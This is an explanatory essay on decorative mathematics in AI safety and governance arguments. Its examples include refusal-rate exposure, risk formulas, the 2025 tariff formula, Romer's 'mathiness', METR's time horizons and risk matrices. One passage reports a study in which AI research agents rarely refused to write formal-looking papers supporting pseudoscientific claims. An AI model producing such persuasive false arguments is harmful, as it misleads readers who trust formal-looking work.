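# Decorative mathematics in AI safety and governance proposals

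## What decorative mathematics is and why it persuades

Decorative mathematics is mathematical notation, numbers or formal structure that a reader could remove from an argument without weakening its support. It appears wherever people argue with figures, including in AI safety, the effort to prevent harm from AI systems, and AI governance, which deals with the rules and institutions around them. Proposals in both fields concern things that are hard to measure, such as how dangerous a system is or how likely a catastrophe is, and they often use equations, scores, indices, probabilities and theorems. Some of this mathematics supports the conclusion, and some is decorative.

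Working mathematics derives, measures, tests or compares something that words alone could not. In a proposal about AI, it might derive a consequence that is hard to see in the premises, expose an assumption, or describe several options in the same terms so that a reader can compare them. Mathematics that does none of these things is decorative, however advanced it is.

A single multiplication can do a good deal of work. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Many benchmarks report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. Yu and colleagues objected that raw refusal rates treat every kind of harmful request as equally common, and they proposed a correction:

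exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence here means how often such requests occur in real chatbot conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, the refusal rates in four categories of harm look similar, all between 0.80 and 0.98. Self-harm has a refusal rate of 0.978 and a prevalence of 5 in 10,000, which gives an exposure of about 1 in 100,000 queries. Violence and extremism has the highest exposure in the table, about 1 in 90, which is roughly a thousand times greater. A reader could not infer this difference from the statement that the model refuses most harmful requests. The formula also makes explicit the assumption that the model refuses real requests about as often as it refuses the benchmark's.

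It even lets a reader catch a mistake. For violence and extremism, the table gives a refusal rate of 0.806, a prevalence of 0.0079 and a result of 0.0115, but (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 is only 0.0015. For sexual content it gives 0.848, 0.0593 and 0.0012, where the result should be 0.0090. Swapping the two prevalences makes both printed results correct, so someone probably transposed them. The error affects which category tops the list, but not the main point, because the gap between the highest and lowest exposure is at least eight hundredfold either way. If Yu and colleagues had written only that exposure varies a lot by category, no reader could have found the error or worked out how little it affects the conclusion.

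Crude mathematics can be useful, but even correct mathematics can be purely decorative. For example, a proposal might state, "Let S be the set of all AI systems and let D ⊂ S be the dangerous ones; then no developer should deploy any member of D." The notation is correct, but the sentence just means that no developer should deploy a dangerous AI system, and the symbols don't help anyone identify which systems are dangerous.

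An author may add a decorative equation sincerely, or may have needed it to think a problem through and then found an argument that stands without it, so the label is not a judgment about motive. It applies to a particular use of a formula, not to the formula itself. The multiplication above would be decorative in a proposal that gave no refusal rates or prevalences and drew no conclusion from the product.

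### Terms for judging a number

Following the usual definitions in measurement science, Yu and colleagues define accuracy as closeness to the true value and precision as the stability of repeated measurements. A bathroom scale that shows 71.3 kg every morning for someone who weighs 68 kg is precise but inaccurate. People also use "precision" to mean how finely a number is stated. False precision is precision in this second sense that goes beyond what the evidence allows. Someone who glances at a jar of sweets and says it holds 1,137 has no better grounds than someone who says "about a thousand".

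A number's measurement scale determines which arithmetic operations on it are meaningful. The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew up the standard classification of scales in the 1940s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains it with familiar examples.

- An ordinal scale gives order only. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. The same goes for a survey that asks people how strongly they agree with a statement, from 1 to 7.
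- On an interval scale, differences have meaning and multiples do not. A rise from 20 °C to 30 °C equals a rise from 30 °C to 40 °C, yet 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is an arbitrary point.
- On a ratio scale, zero means none of the thing, so multiples have meaning too. A 60 kg sack is twice as heavy as a 30 kg one.

The scales differ in how their values can be relabelled without losing information. Ordinal ratings can take any new labels that keep the order, so 1, 2, 3 could become 1, 10, 50. An interval scale allows multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale allows only the multiplication, as in converting inches to centimetres.

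Construct validity is how well a tool "actually measures what it claims to measure", to use the definition of validity in *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of AI safety research priorities from an international conference. A school that judged its pupils' love of reading by counting library loans would give a high score to a child who borrowed many books and read none. In an AI example from Yu and colleagues, a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, but the harm users encounter has not necessarily halved, because nobody has established how the score relates to harm.

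Sensitivity analysis means changing inputs or assumptions within reason to see whether the conclusion changes. For example, a family that can afford a mortgage at 4% interest might also work out the payments at 6%. If it can still afford them, a rise to 6% doesn't change the decision. If it can't, the decision depends on the interest rate, and the family needs to find out more about it.

A subjective probability is a number that expresses a person's degree of belief, whether or not it comes from data or a model. Someone who says a friend has a 70% chance of arriving on time probably hasn't counted anything. She must still give a 30% chance to the friend not arriving on time, and a listener can compare her 70% with someone else's 40%. Unlike a rating, the number can't be relabeled for convenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places probabilities on what Stevens called an "absolute"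 scale, which permits no change to the values.

### An invented risk formula

Suppose that a proposal ranks AI systems with the following formula, invented here for illustration:

Risk = Capability × Autonomy / Oversight

An expert rates each factor from 1 to 5. The formula looks sensible, since capability and autonomy raise risk and oversight lowers it. System X gets 4 for capability, 4 for autonomy and 2 for oversight. System Y gets 5, 5 and 3, and comes out as riskier. Suppose a colleague numbers the same five grades from 0 to 4 instead.

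| | Ratings on 1–5 | Risk | Same ratings on 0–4 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 4, 4, 2 | 8 | 3, 3, 1 | 9 |
| System Y | 5, 5, 3 | 8.33 | 4, 4, 2 | 8 |

X is now the riskier system. Neither system has changed and the expert has not revised a single judgment, so the ranking came from the labels. (The two decimals in 8.33 are false precision as well, given that they come from whole-number grades.)

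Multiplying and dividing the grades assumes that they are on ratio scales. A grade of 2 for oversight would have to mean twice as much oversight as a grade of 1, and the expert never said that. Interval scales would not be enough, because they allow every label to be moved down by one, which can change the ranking. If all three factors were on ratio scales, a change of units would multiply every system's score by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged.

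Some comparisons do not depend on the choice of labels. A System Z with ratings of 5, 4 and 2 would be more capable than X and otherwise the same. Z scores 10 against X's 8 on the first labels and 12 against 9 on the second, and any other positive labels in the same order would also put Z ahead. But the formula is decorative here, because one hardly needs it to conclude that the more capable of two equally autonomous and equally supervised systems is the riskier. Comparing X with Y is harder, because Y is more capable and more autonomous but also more closely supervised. Which is riskier depends on whether the extra oversight makes up for the extra capability and autonomy. The formula ranks them according to an arbitrary choice of labels, so it misleads in the case where it seems to add something.

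Arithmetic on ordinal ratings can be useful. Stevens, who drew up rules against it, admitted that psychologists got fruitful results from averaging ordinal scales. The measurement theorist R. Duncan Luce defended such rules on the ground that conclusions would otherwise "depend on which arbitrary representation we have used". The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) replied in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that a ban does not work in practice, because the forbidden statistics have often given results that were scientifically meaningful and useful for decisions. They retell a parable by Frederic Lord about a professor who sells football jerseys and is accused of giving the freshmen unusually low numbers. Jersey numbers are only names, so under Stevens's rules nobody may average them. A statistician averages them anyway, because that is how one tests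 whether the numbers were too low.

Velleman and Wilkinson have the stronger argument in practice, but it doesn't justify the invented formula, whose conclusion flipped under a relabelling that should have made no difference. Anyone can check for that in a minute without first settling what arithmetic is permissible. Real scoring systems are more elaborate, but the grades that go into them are often no better grounded. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those have a principled justification for the levels.

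A careful person may write such a formula partly because seeing numbers prompts people to calculate. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022), in *When and why people perform mindless math*, ran three preregistered studies with 3,193 participants and found that people who see numbers in a problem tend to calculate even when the correct answer needs no calculation. Raising the numerical demands of the problems led participants to do more needless arithmetic and give fewer correct answers. An author who has already turned "high" into 4 may well feel the same urge to calculate.

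### Does notation persuade?

The worry about decorative mathematics is that it makes claims more convincing without supporting them. The best-known evidence comes from Kimmo Eriksson, who moved from pure mathematics into interdisciplinary social science and came to suspect that his new colleagues were too much in awe of mathematics. Eriksson (2012) tested this suspicion in *The nonsense math effect*. He used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, to recruit 200 American adults who reported a postgraduate degree (88% a master's, 12% a PhD) and experience of reading research.

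Each participant read two real abstracts from good journals, one about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and the other about the effect of a criminal record on the job prospects of black and white applicants. Eriksson chose one of the two at random and added a sentence to the end, adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The sentence contained an equation and described it as a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects". Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything that the symbols could stand for. Participants then rated the quality of the research in each abstract from 0 to 100, and Eriksson subtracted the plain abstract's rating from that of the one with the equation.

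| Field of degree | Mean advantage from the equation | Standard deviation | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other fields, such as education | 13.9 | 23.3 | 31 |
| Humanities and social science | 6.6 | 21.2 | 84 |
| Medicine | 3.0 | 16.0 | 16 |
| Mathematics, science and technology | −1.3 | 19.2 | 69 |
| All fields together | 4.7 | 21.0 | 200 |

The overall advantage of 4.7 points is a bit over a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small but statistically clear. The differences between fields are also clear, but the results for individual groups are less so. The medical group had only 16 people, too few to conclude much. For the group with degrees in mathematics, science and technology, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +3, so a modest effect is possible there too. The effect was no weaker among participants who had read over 100 research reports than among those who had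 read 10 to 100.

Eriksson presumed that people without mathematical training could not see that the equation was meaningless, but he noted that he had not tested this and that some other difference between the fields might explain the result. He cited a similar 2008 finding by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made psychological explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

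Eriksson's study also did not test an abstract with an extra nonsense sentence that lacked an equation, so some of the advantage may have come from the sentence and not from the symbols. Padding can raise scores without any mathematics. In a randomised trial, *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) compared original reviews of scientific papers with needlessly lengthened versions, and evaluators gave the longer ones a mean score of 4.29, against 3.73 for the originals. Still, length alone would not obviously explain why Eriksson's effect varied so much by field.

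There is no well-known direct replication. The nearest evidence concerns a 2014 study in which Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that trivial graphs and formulas made advertisements more persuasive. The study's entry in FORRT's replication database, *Blinded with science*, lists only one attempt to repeat it, by Dragicevic and Jansen in 2018, and records that attempt as failed. So the experimental evidence that formulas impress people comes largely from one moderately sized study that used one nonsense sentence.

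Evidence from publishing is more plentiful but harder to interpret. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), observed that more equations tend to convince reviewers of a paper's technical depth, even when the equations are hard to decipher. They borrowed the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for prose and symbols mixed so loosely that claims go unsupported by either. Lipton recalled an experienced colleague telling him, early in his PhD, that a paper needed more equations. This is insider testimony rather than measurement, but *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) reports a correlation consistent with it. Papers with more equations got higher contribution scores from reviewers, but hardly higher novelty scores. The equations may have impressed the reviewers, or papers with more equations may simply have contributed more.

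In biology, however, equations are associated with fewer citations. The Aperiodical (2012), a mathematics blog, reported on a study that found 28% fewer citations for each additional equation per page in the main text, but no such loss for equations in an appendix. This is compatible with Eriksson's result, because his participants had to grade an abstract whatever they thought of it, whereas a biologist can stop reading a paper full of algebra and cite another. The same notation could improve readers' opinion of a proposal and make them less likely to read it closely.

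Readers may not check the mathematics. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of peer review by AI models, found that 42.7% of human reviews engaged substantively with equations or formal results. The remaining 57.3% don't necessarily show neglect, because some papers contain little mathematics. Among the AI reviewers, the share ranged from 28.6% for DeepSeek to 75.8% for GPT-5.

An AI reviewer can engage with a paper's content and still not penalize its errors. *PaperAnchor* (2026) took 60 recent papers and altered five numbers in each so that they contradicted the rest of the text. More than nine in ten of the AI-written reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, yet the scores barely fell. Deleting the same five numbers lowered scores by no more than the ordinary difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper.

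Formal-looking arguments have become very easy to produce. For *PseudoBench* (2026), researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two universities asked seven AI research agents, running on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7, to write papers supporting 200 pseudoscientific claims. The agents rarely refused, and on average they took between three and a half and fourteen minutes per paper. They kept the original claim most faithfully in physics, engineering and earth science (scores of about 86 to 87 out of 100), and less so in mathematics and mysticism (about 74 to 75). The researchers' explanation is that physics and related fields offer formulas and models to build with but often no quick way to refute the result, while anyone can check a mathematical claim by calculation. Many claims about future AI risk also have plenty of formalism to draw on and are slow to refute. The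 instructions in the main experiment pushed the agents towards agreement, but with neutral instructions one of them, OpenAI's Codex, still wrote a supporting paper for 51.5% of the claims.

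## Testing whether an equation adds anything to the argument

Formal arguments are now easy to produce, so readers need a quick way to check them. The following procedure usually takes a few minutes and requires no more than school algebra.

1. Restate the equation as an ordinary sentence.
2. Ask what each symbol refers to and how somebody would measure it.
3. Check the units. Both sides must have the same unit, and a sum of dollars and incidents has no meaning.
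4. Look for constants that the author chose, and ask where they came from.
5. Look for terms that cancel, or that cannot affect the result for some other reason.
6. Apply the deletion test: take the mathematics out of the argument, keep the words, and ask what support has gone.

The last step checks whether the argument loses support without the equation, because an author can always state the conclusion without it. The argument has lost support if the reader can no longer derive a consequence, compare two options or check a figure. The test also works on parts of an equation, since one term may add nothing to the argument even when the others do.

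An equation that passes this test can still be wrong. If a formula with bad inputs is the only basis for a conclusion, deleting it leaves the conclusion unsupported, so the formula is not decorative even though the argument is weak.

### The "reciprocal tariff" formula of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced tariffs (taxes on imports) on goods from almost every country. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *How to Recalculate the Reciprocal Tariffs*, the White House listed a figure for what each country supposedly charged on American goods, including trade barriers and currency manipulation. The new American tariff was half that figure or 10%, whichever was higher.

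The method appears in USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, a short note by the Office of the US Trade Representative. Leaving out the subscripts that mark the country, the formula is:

Δτ = (x − m) / (ε × φ × m)

Here Δτ is the change in the American tariff on a country, x is American exports to that country and m is American imports from it. Epsilon (ε) is the price elasticity of imports, the percentage change in imports when their price rises by 1%. Phi (φ) is the pass-through, the share of a tariff that shows up in the import price.

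A tariff increase of Δτ raises import prices by φ × Δτ, which changes imports by ε × φ × Δτ × m dollars. Setting the new level of imports equal to exports gives m + ε × φ × Δτ × m = x, and solving for Δτ gives the formula. In words, the United States should raise its tariff on a country until it buys no more from that country than it sells there.

**What the symbols refer to.** Customs data supply x and m, and economists estimate ε and φ from past price changes. USTR's note makes a sign error, defining ε as negative, since people buy less when prices rise, but then setting it at 4. Taken literally, the formula prescribes a negative tariff on every country with which the United States has a trade deficit. The intended value was clearly −4, and the error changed no tariff. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) reversed x and m, taking x to be the other country's exports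 and m to be its imports.

The formula passes the units check. The dollars cancel, and ε and φ have no units, so the result is a pure number, as a tariff rate should be.

USTR chose 4 for the elasticity and 0.25 for the pass-through. Their product is 1, so both terms drop out. Ignoring the sign, the formula reduces to the trade deficit with a country divided by imports from it.

For example, the United States imported $438 billion of Chinese goods in 2024 and had a $295 billion trade deficit with China, according to figures relayed in beSpacific's *Trade war*. Dividing 295 by 438 gives 67%, and half of that is 34%, the tariff Trump announced. The halving and the 10% minimum determined the final tariff rates, but neither is in the formula.

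**Deletion.** Removing ε and φ from the Trump administration's tariff formula leaves every announced tariff unchanged. Fortune's *Trump’s tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols* (2025) reported that experts had pointed out that the symbols seemed to serve no purpose. The subtraction and division did produce the rates, but they don't support the claim that the rates match foreign trade barriers. A White House spokesman insisted that "we literally calculated tariff and non tariff barriers", but the formula yields the American tariff that would balance trade under certain assumptions. The Tax Foundation noticed that the administration seemed to be using the same expression for both the foreign barriers and the American tariff.

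USTR explains in prose why it treats trade deficits and trade barriers as the same. Working out the effect of each of tens of thousands of foreign taxes and regulations would be "complex, if not impossible", so the office used the deficit as a proxy for all of them. It argued that if deficits persist because of such barriers, a tariff that offsets the deficit is reciprocal and fair. The argument depends on barriers causing the deficits, which the equation does not establish. Brent Neiman, an economist whose research the note cited, rejected that premise in *The Trump White House cited my research to justify tariffs* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025). He argued that Americans spend more on Sri Lankan clothes than Sri Lankans spend on American gas turbines because the countries differ in resources and development, not because trade is unfair.

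Neiman also objected to the pass-through value of 0.25. He and three colleagues had studied the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 on Chinese goods and found that a 20% tariff made importers pay nearly 19% more, a pass-through of about 95%. USTR cited a separate result from the same study, the low pass-through to shelf prices at two retailers. Neiman did not know where the 0.25 came from.

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made the same objection in *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025) and recalculated the tariffs with a pass-through of 0.945. Lesotho's tariff fell from 50% to 13.2%, the highest of the corrected rates. All but 12 of the countries with announced rates above 10% dropped to the 10% minimum.

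An unnamed White House official replied that people choose between cars by retail price, so retail pass-through was the right measure. He added that an elasticity of 2 might have been more reasonable than 4, which would have doubled the tariffs. AEI's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025) answered that the government's note defines pass-through, φ, by import prices. AEI's argument is stronger because the note defines the elasticity, ε, by import prices too. Retail pass-through could make sense if ε also referred to retail prices.

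The range of values in the dispute makes an easy sensitivity analysis for China.

| Elasticity | Pass-through | Product | Rate that balances trade | Half, with 10% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 67% | 34% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 3.78 | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 135% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.945 | 1.89 | 36% | 18% |

The two terms cancelled in the published calculation, but they would have mattered a great deal if USTR had given them other values. Because USTR published them, economists could see which number was wrong and work out by how much. They could not have done this if the note had given only the deficit divided by imports.

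Later estimates of pass-through were much higher than 0.25. *Tariffs in 2025* (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, 2026) estimates that 90% of the 2025 tariffs passed through to the prices importers paid, with a range of 80% to 100% depending on the method. NBER's *The Pass-Through of US Tariffs* (2026) summarises work by Neiman and Gita Gopinath that put the figure at 94%.

The tariffs ended for a legal reason, not a mathematical one. Trump had already paused them when the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 on 20 February 2026 that the emergency powers law he had used does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). By August the government had repaid more than $115 billion of the $166 billion it owed importers (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*). A temporary global tariff followed the ruling, and then,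 in July, tariffs of 10% or 12.5% on 60 countries. These rates depend on whether a country bans imports made with forced labour (Holland & Knight, 2026, *And the (Tariff) Beat Goes On*). In November the administration proposed further duties on 14 trading partners over excess factory capacity (Almazora, 2026, *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*).

### Romer on mathiness

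USTR defined φ in terms of import prices but gave it a value based on retail prices. Paul Romer had criticized the same sort of gap in academic economics in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015). He wrote that mathiness "leaves ample room for slippage", whereas good mathematical theory ties each word tightly to a symbol and each symbol to something observable.

Romer praised Solow's 1956 theory of growth, in which the word "capital" corresponds to a variable, to figures in the national accounts, and to machines and buildings that anyone can see. Gary Becker made similar connections for "human capital". Romer's own example, a simple model of the benefit from inventing the mobile phone, shows what such mathematics can add. With convenient values for supply and demand, a monopoly or tax that doubles the price relative to cost reduces the benefit by a quarter. Expanding the market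 from a village of a hundred people to ten billion connected people multiplies the benefit by a hundred million. Words could convey that market size matters more than monopoly, but they could hardly convey how much more.

One paper Romer criticized, by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, added an input called "location" to the production of goods. Romer objected that location has no unit of measurement and refers to nothing a person could observe. McGrattan and Prescott nevertheless assumed that a country's supply of location is proportional to its population, and Romer asked whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much of it as a 5-year-old. His objection applies the second step of the procedure, and if he described the paper fairly, it does badly on that step.

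He alleged a more specific error in a 2014 paper by Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll, who modelled growth as people learning from one another. In their model, growth continues forever at a steady rate only if some people already have knowledge of every level, however high. Since this is hard to believe, they offered an alternative that they called "observationally equivalent", in which knowledge starts out limited and new knowledge arrives at an arbitrarily low rate.

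Suppose growth is zero until the new knowledge arrives and 2% a year afterwards. If the chance of arrival is one in a thousand each year, the average wait is a thousand years. Growth will eventually reach 2% however small the yearly chance is, but in any particular year, say year 100, it will almost certainly still be zero if that chance is small enough. Letting time run to infinity first and then shrinking the arrival rate to zero therefore gives 2%, while the opposite order gives 0%. Romer accused Lucas and Moll of choosing the convenient order. Every real observation is made at some date, so the two versions of the economy would look quite different to an observer.

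Romer did not count every error as mathiness. He pointed out a flaw in one of Lucas's proofs and said that such oversights are distressingly easy to make. He was more worried that no colleague, reviewer or editor had caught it. He argued that readers who waste too much time on bad mathematics will stop reading papers with symbols in them, and authors will then have no reason to work hard to get the mathematics right.

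The replies were mixed. According to Romer, Lucas and Moll heard the objection before publication but kept the passage. The economist Joshua Gans wrote a guide to the dispute, noting that Romer was criticizing his own adviser, Lucas, among others. Brad DeLong, another economist, shared it in Equitable Growth's *Must Read* and said more bluntly that the Chicago school of economics was going through the motions. In Equitable Growth's *Over at Project Syndicate*, DeLong also addressed Lucas's claim that knowledge embodied in machines and blueprints cannot sustain growth by itself. He wrote that this holds only in models where the return on such capital eventually falls to zero.

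But DeLong did not accept all of Romer's examples. Romer had used work by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith to criticise how Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman presented a formula for the ratio of wealth to income. In Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality*, DeLong argued that it was Krusell and Smith whose algebra was disconnected from the real world. A commenter on the Information Transfer Economics blog post *From Paul Romer's extended mathiness appendix* (2015) made the same charge against Romer, asking who lives in an economy that never has innovation. That objection is weak because Lucas and Moll, not Romer, proposed letting innovation become arbitrarily rare.

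Matthew Watson, a political economist, objected more generally that Romer treats lasting disagreement as a sign that someone has abandoned scientific norms, when the two sides may want different things from the economy. He has a point, since economists who agreed that mathiness was a problem disagreed about who was guilty of it. The word is therefore not much use as a verdict. A specific claim such as "these two limits give different answers" is more useful because readers can check it whatever they think of Lucas.

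### The case for formal models

Economists have good reasons for using mathematics. Paul Samuelson, who helped make the subject mathematical, argued in 1947 that most of its main ideas were already mathematical. Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics* (2015) reports his view that expressing them in narrative form took "mental gymnastics".

Paul Krugman defended formal models in "Two Cheers for Formalism" (1998), partly because they catch errors that sound reasonable in prose. In the 1990s he wrote about one such error, the fear that poor countries would attract huge amounts of foreign investment and also run huge trade surpluses. A country can't do both at once, because if it takes in more capital than it sends abroad, it must spend more abroad than it earns there. Many commentators had missed this identity, which can be written in one line.

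Dani Rodrik argued in *Economics Rules* (2015) that economists use mathematics because they are not clever enough to do without it. A writer can overlook a missing step more easily in an essay than in a derivation. Rodrik added that economists have many models, each valid under its own assumptions, and that they go wrong when they mistake one for the only model.

The tariff note partly supports this. To derive the formula, USTR had to state that it was ignoring exchange rates and knock-on effects elsewhere in the economy. Neiman criticized that assumption, pointing out that a tariff on Japanese car parts may simply increase imports from Mexico. But stating an assumption only helps if readers examine it, and Romer complained that economists had stopped doing so.

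### Disputes in political science and machine learning

Arguments about decorative equations are older than Romer's word for them. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), the political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote down three relations:

- social mobilisation / economic development = social frustration
- social frustration / mobility opportunities = political participation
- political participation / political institutionalisation = political instability

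When the US National Academy of Sciences considered Huntington for membership in 1986 and again in 1987, the mathematician Serge Lang campaigned against him, and the members voted him down both times. Lang drew on earlier criticism by another mathematician, Neal Koblitz. They asked how anyone would measure social frustration, and in what units. Lang also attacked Huntington for classing apartheid South Africa as a "satisfied" society.

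Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics, defended the equations as statements about direction, meaning that frustration rises with mobilisation and falls with development. Jared Diamond argued in a 1987 essay that social scientists often find workable measures for concepts that sound vague.

Substituting each of Huntington's equations into the next gives instability as mobilisation divided by the product of development, mobility opportunities and institutionalisation. This fits Simon's reading, that instability rises with mobilisation and falls with the other three, but a sentence can express that just as well. Only the division signs imply anything more, for instance that doubling both mobilisation and development leaves instability unchanged. Testing that claim would require ratio scales, which Huntington did not supply, and his book doesn't rely on the claim. The equations therefore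 fail the deletion test, but this doesn't settle whether the theory they summarise is right or whether Huntington belonged in the Academy.

In 2018, Lipton and Steinhardt criticized machine learning papers, including some of their own, for mathiness. They objected in particular to theorems that lend a paper authority without bearing on its main claim. One example was the 2014 paper that introduced Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network's parameters during training. It included a proof that Adam converges on convex problems, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the evidence that Adam worked for it came from experiments.

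In 2018 Sashank Reddi and colleagues found an error in the 2014 paper's convergence proof and constructed a simple convex problem on which Adam fails to converge. This amounted to a deletion test, and engineers went on using Adam much as before because their confidence had never come from the theorem. Although the theorem was decorative in the 2014 paper, it led to useful mathematics elsewhere. Reddi and colleagues proposed a modified method, and in 2022 Yushun Zhang and colleagues proved that the original can converge if its settings suit the problem.

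### Two equations about the future of AI

An equation that passes comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They wanted a single measure for comparing models released years apart, and modelled the chance that an AI system completes a task as follows:

P(success) = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the system's "time horizon", and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. In words, a system has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task as long as its horizon, and the chance falls as tasks get longer.

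METR measured t by timing people and estimated h and β from each system's successes and failures, so it did not pick the constants itself. Switching from minutes to hours does not change log h − log t, which depends only on the ratio of the two times.

For a system with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, using natural logarithms, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour one. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a rival model in which a system has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work. With the same horizon, that model gives 84% on the 15-minute task but 6% on the four-hour one, so results on long tasks could help decide between the two.

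The equation let Kwa and colleagues turn a long list of successes and failures on tasks of different lengths into an estimate that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Most of the tasks involved software and had clear criteria for success, so it is unclear how far the trend extends to messier work. That limits what the estimate measures, but the equation still adds to the argument.

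One that fails, at least for its main purpose, comes from William MacAskill's essay *Introducing Better Futures* (2025). MacAskill wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. He argues that people who care about the long-term future concentrate too much on preventing catastrophe and too little on making the future good if we avoid one. His simple model is a product:

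expected value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total catastrophe this century. Flourishing is the value of the future if we do avoid it, as a percentage of the best we could feasibly achieve. MacAskill supposes, for illustration, that Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%. The expected value is then 8%. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points, while perfect flourishing would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72. On these numbers, the shortfall in flourishing is 36 times as large a problem as the risk of not surviving.

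Nobody knows how to measure Flourishing, and MacAskill makes clear that he chose the two percentages himself. A less obvious problem is that the product of the two factors, S and F, cancels when the possible gains are compared. Perfect flourishing would add S − SF and certain survival would add F − SF, so flourishing offers the larger gain exactly when S is greater than F. The factor further from its maximum has more room to improve. A reader who accepts that survival is likely and that the future will probably fall far short of its best can therefore reach MacAskill's conclusion without multiplying anything.

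The multiplication adds the figure of 36, but that figure depends heavily on the inputs. If Flourishing is 30% instead of 10%, the figure drops to about 9. Apart from the comparison, the model also makes clear that preventing extinction is worth more if the future will be better. MacAskill's reasons for thinking that Flourishing is low are in the essays that follow, and the multiplication gives a reader who doubts them no further reason to accept them.

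## Checking risk scores and risk matrices

MacAskill multiplied two percentages that he had chosen. Organisations do something similar when they combine a harm's likelihood with its severity, and many use a table called a risk matrix. Its rows are levels of likelihood, its columns are levels of severity, and each cell gives a rating. The following matrix is an invented example of one a company might use for its AI products.

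| Chance per year | Loss under $1m | Loss of $1m to $10m | Loss over $10m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Medium | High | High |
| 10% to 50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

The ratings look reasonable, and people can use them without doing any arithmetic. Because this matrix defines its categories in numbers, a reader can also check the ratings against the expected loss, the chance of a loss multiplied by its size.

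In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox identified poor resolution as one fault of such tables. An 11% chance of losing $1.1 million and a 49% chance of losing $9.9 million both fall in the middle cell and get the same rating, although the expected losses are $121,000 and $4.85 million, a fortyfold difference. Cox reported that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%.

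A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. The company's matrix rates a 55% chance of losing $1.1 million as High and a 9.5% chance of losing $9.5 million as Low, but the first has an expected loss of $605,000 and the second $902,500. A company that works through its High risks first and accepts its Low ones would spend money on the smaller risk and ignore the larger.

Such reversals may be rare if likely harms also tend to be severe, but Cox showed that they can happen most of the time when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. He used a matrix that divides likelihood and severity, which both run from 0 to 1, into two levels, with anything above 0.5 counting as high. The matrix rates a hazard High if both are high, Low if both are low, and Medium otherwise. Suppose every hazard a company faces has a likelihood equal to 0.75 minus its severity.

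| Severity | Likelihood | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

Every Low risk on this line has a product of at least 0.125, and every Medium risk has a smaller product. Someone who uses the matrix to choose between a Medium and a Low risk will therefore always choose wrongly, while tossing a coin would be right half the time.

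The likelihood and severity of AI harms are probably negatively correlated, since chatbots make small mistakes constantly and catastrophes are rare. But a negative correlation alone doesn't make a matrix worse than random guessing. If likelihood equalled 1 minus severity, nearly every hazard would be rated Medium, and the matrix would be useless but not misleading. Cox's remark is a warning that a matrix can do worse than random guessing, and it gives no estimate of how often that happens.

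### What a matrix is good for

The comparison with expected loss is a little unfair, because people often use a matrix when they have no numbers to multiply. Filling one in takes minutes, makes a group discuss likelihood and severity separately, and leaves a record that others can dispute. In easy cases, where one hazard is both more likely and more severe than another, no sensible matrix will give it the lower rating.

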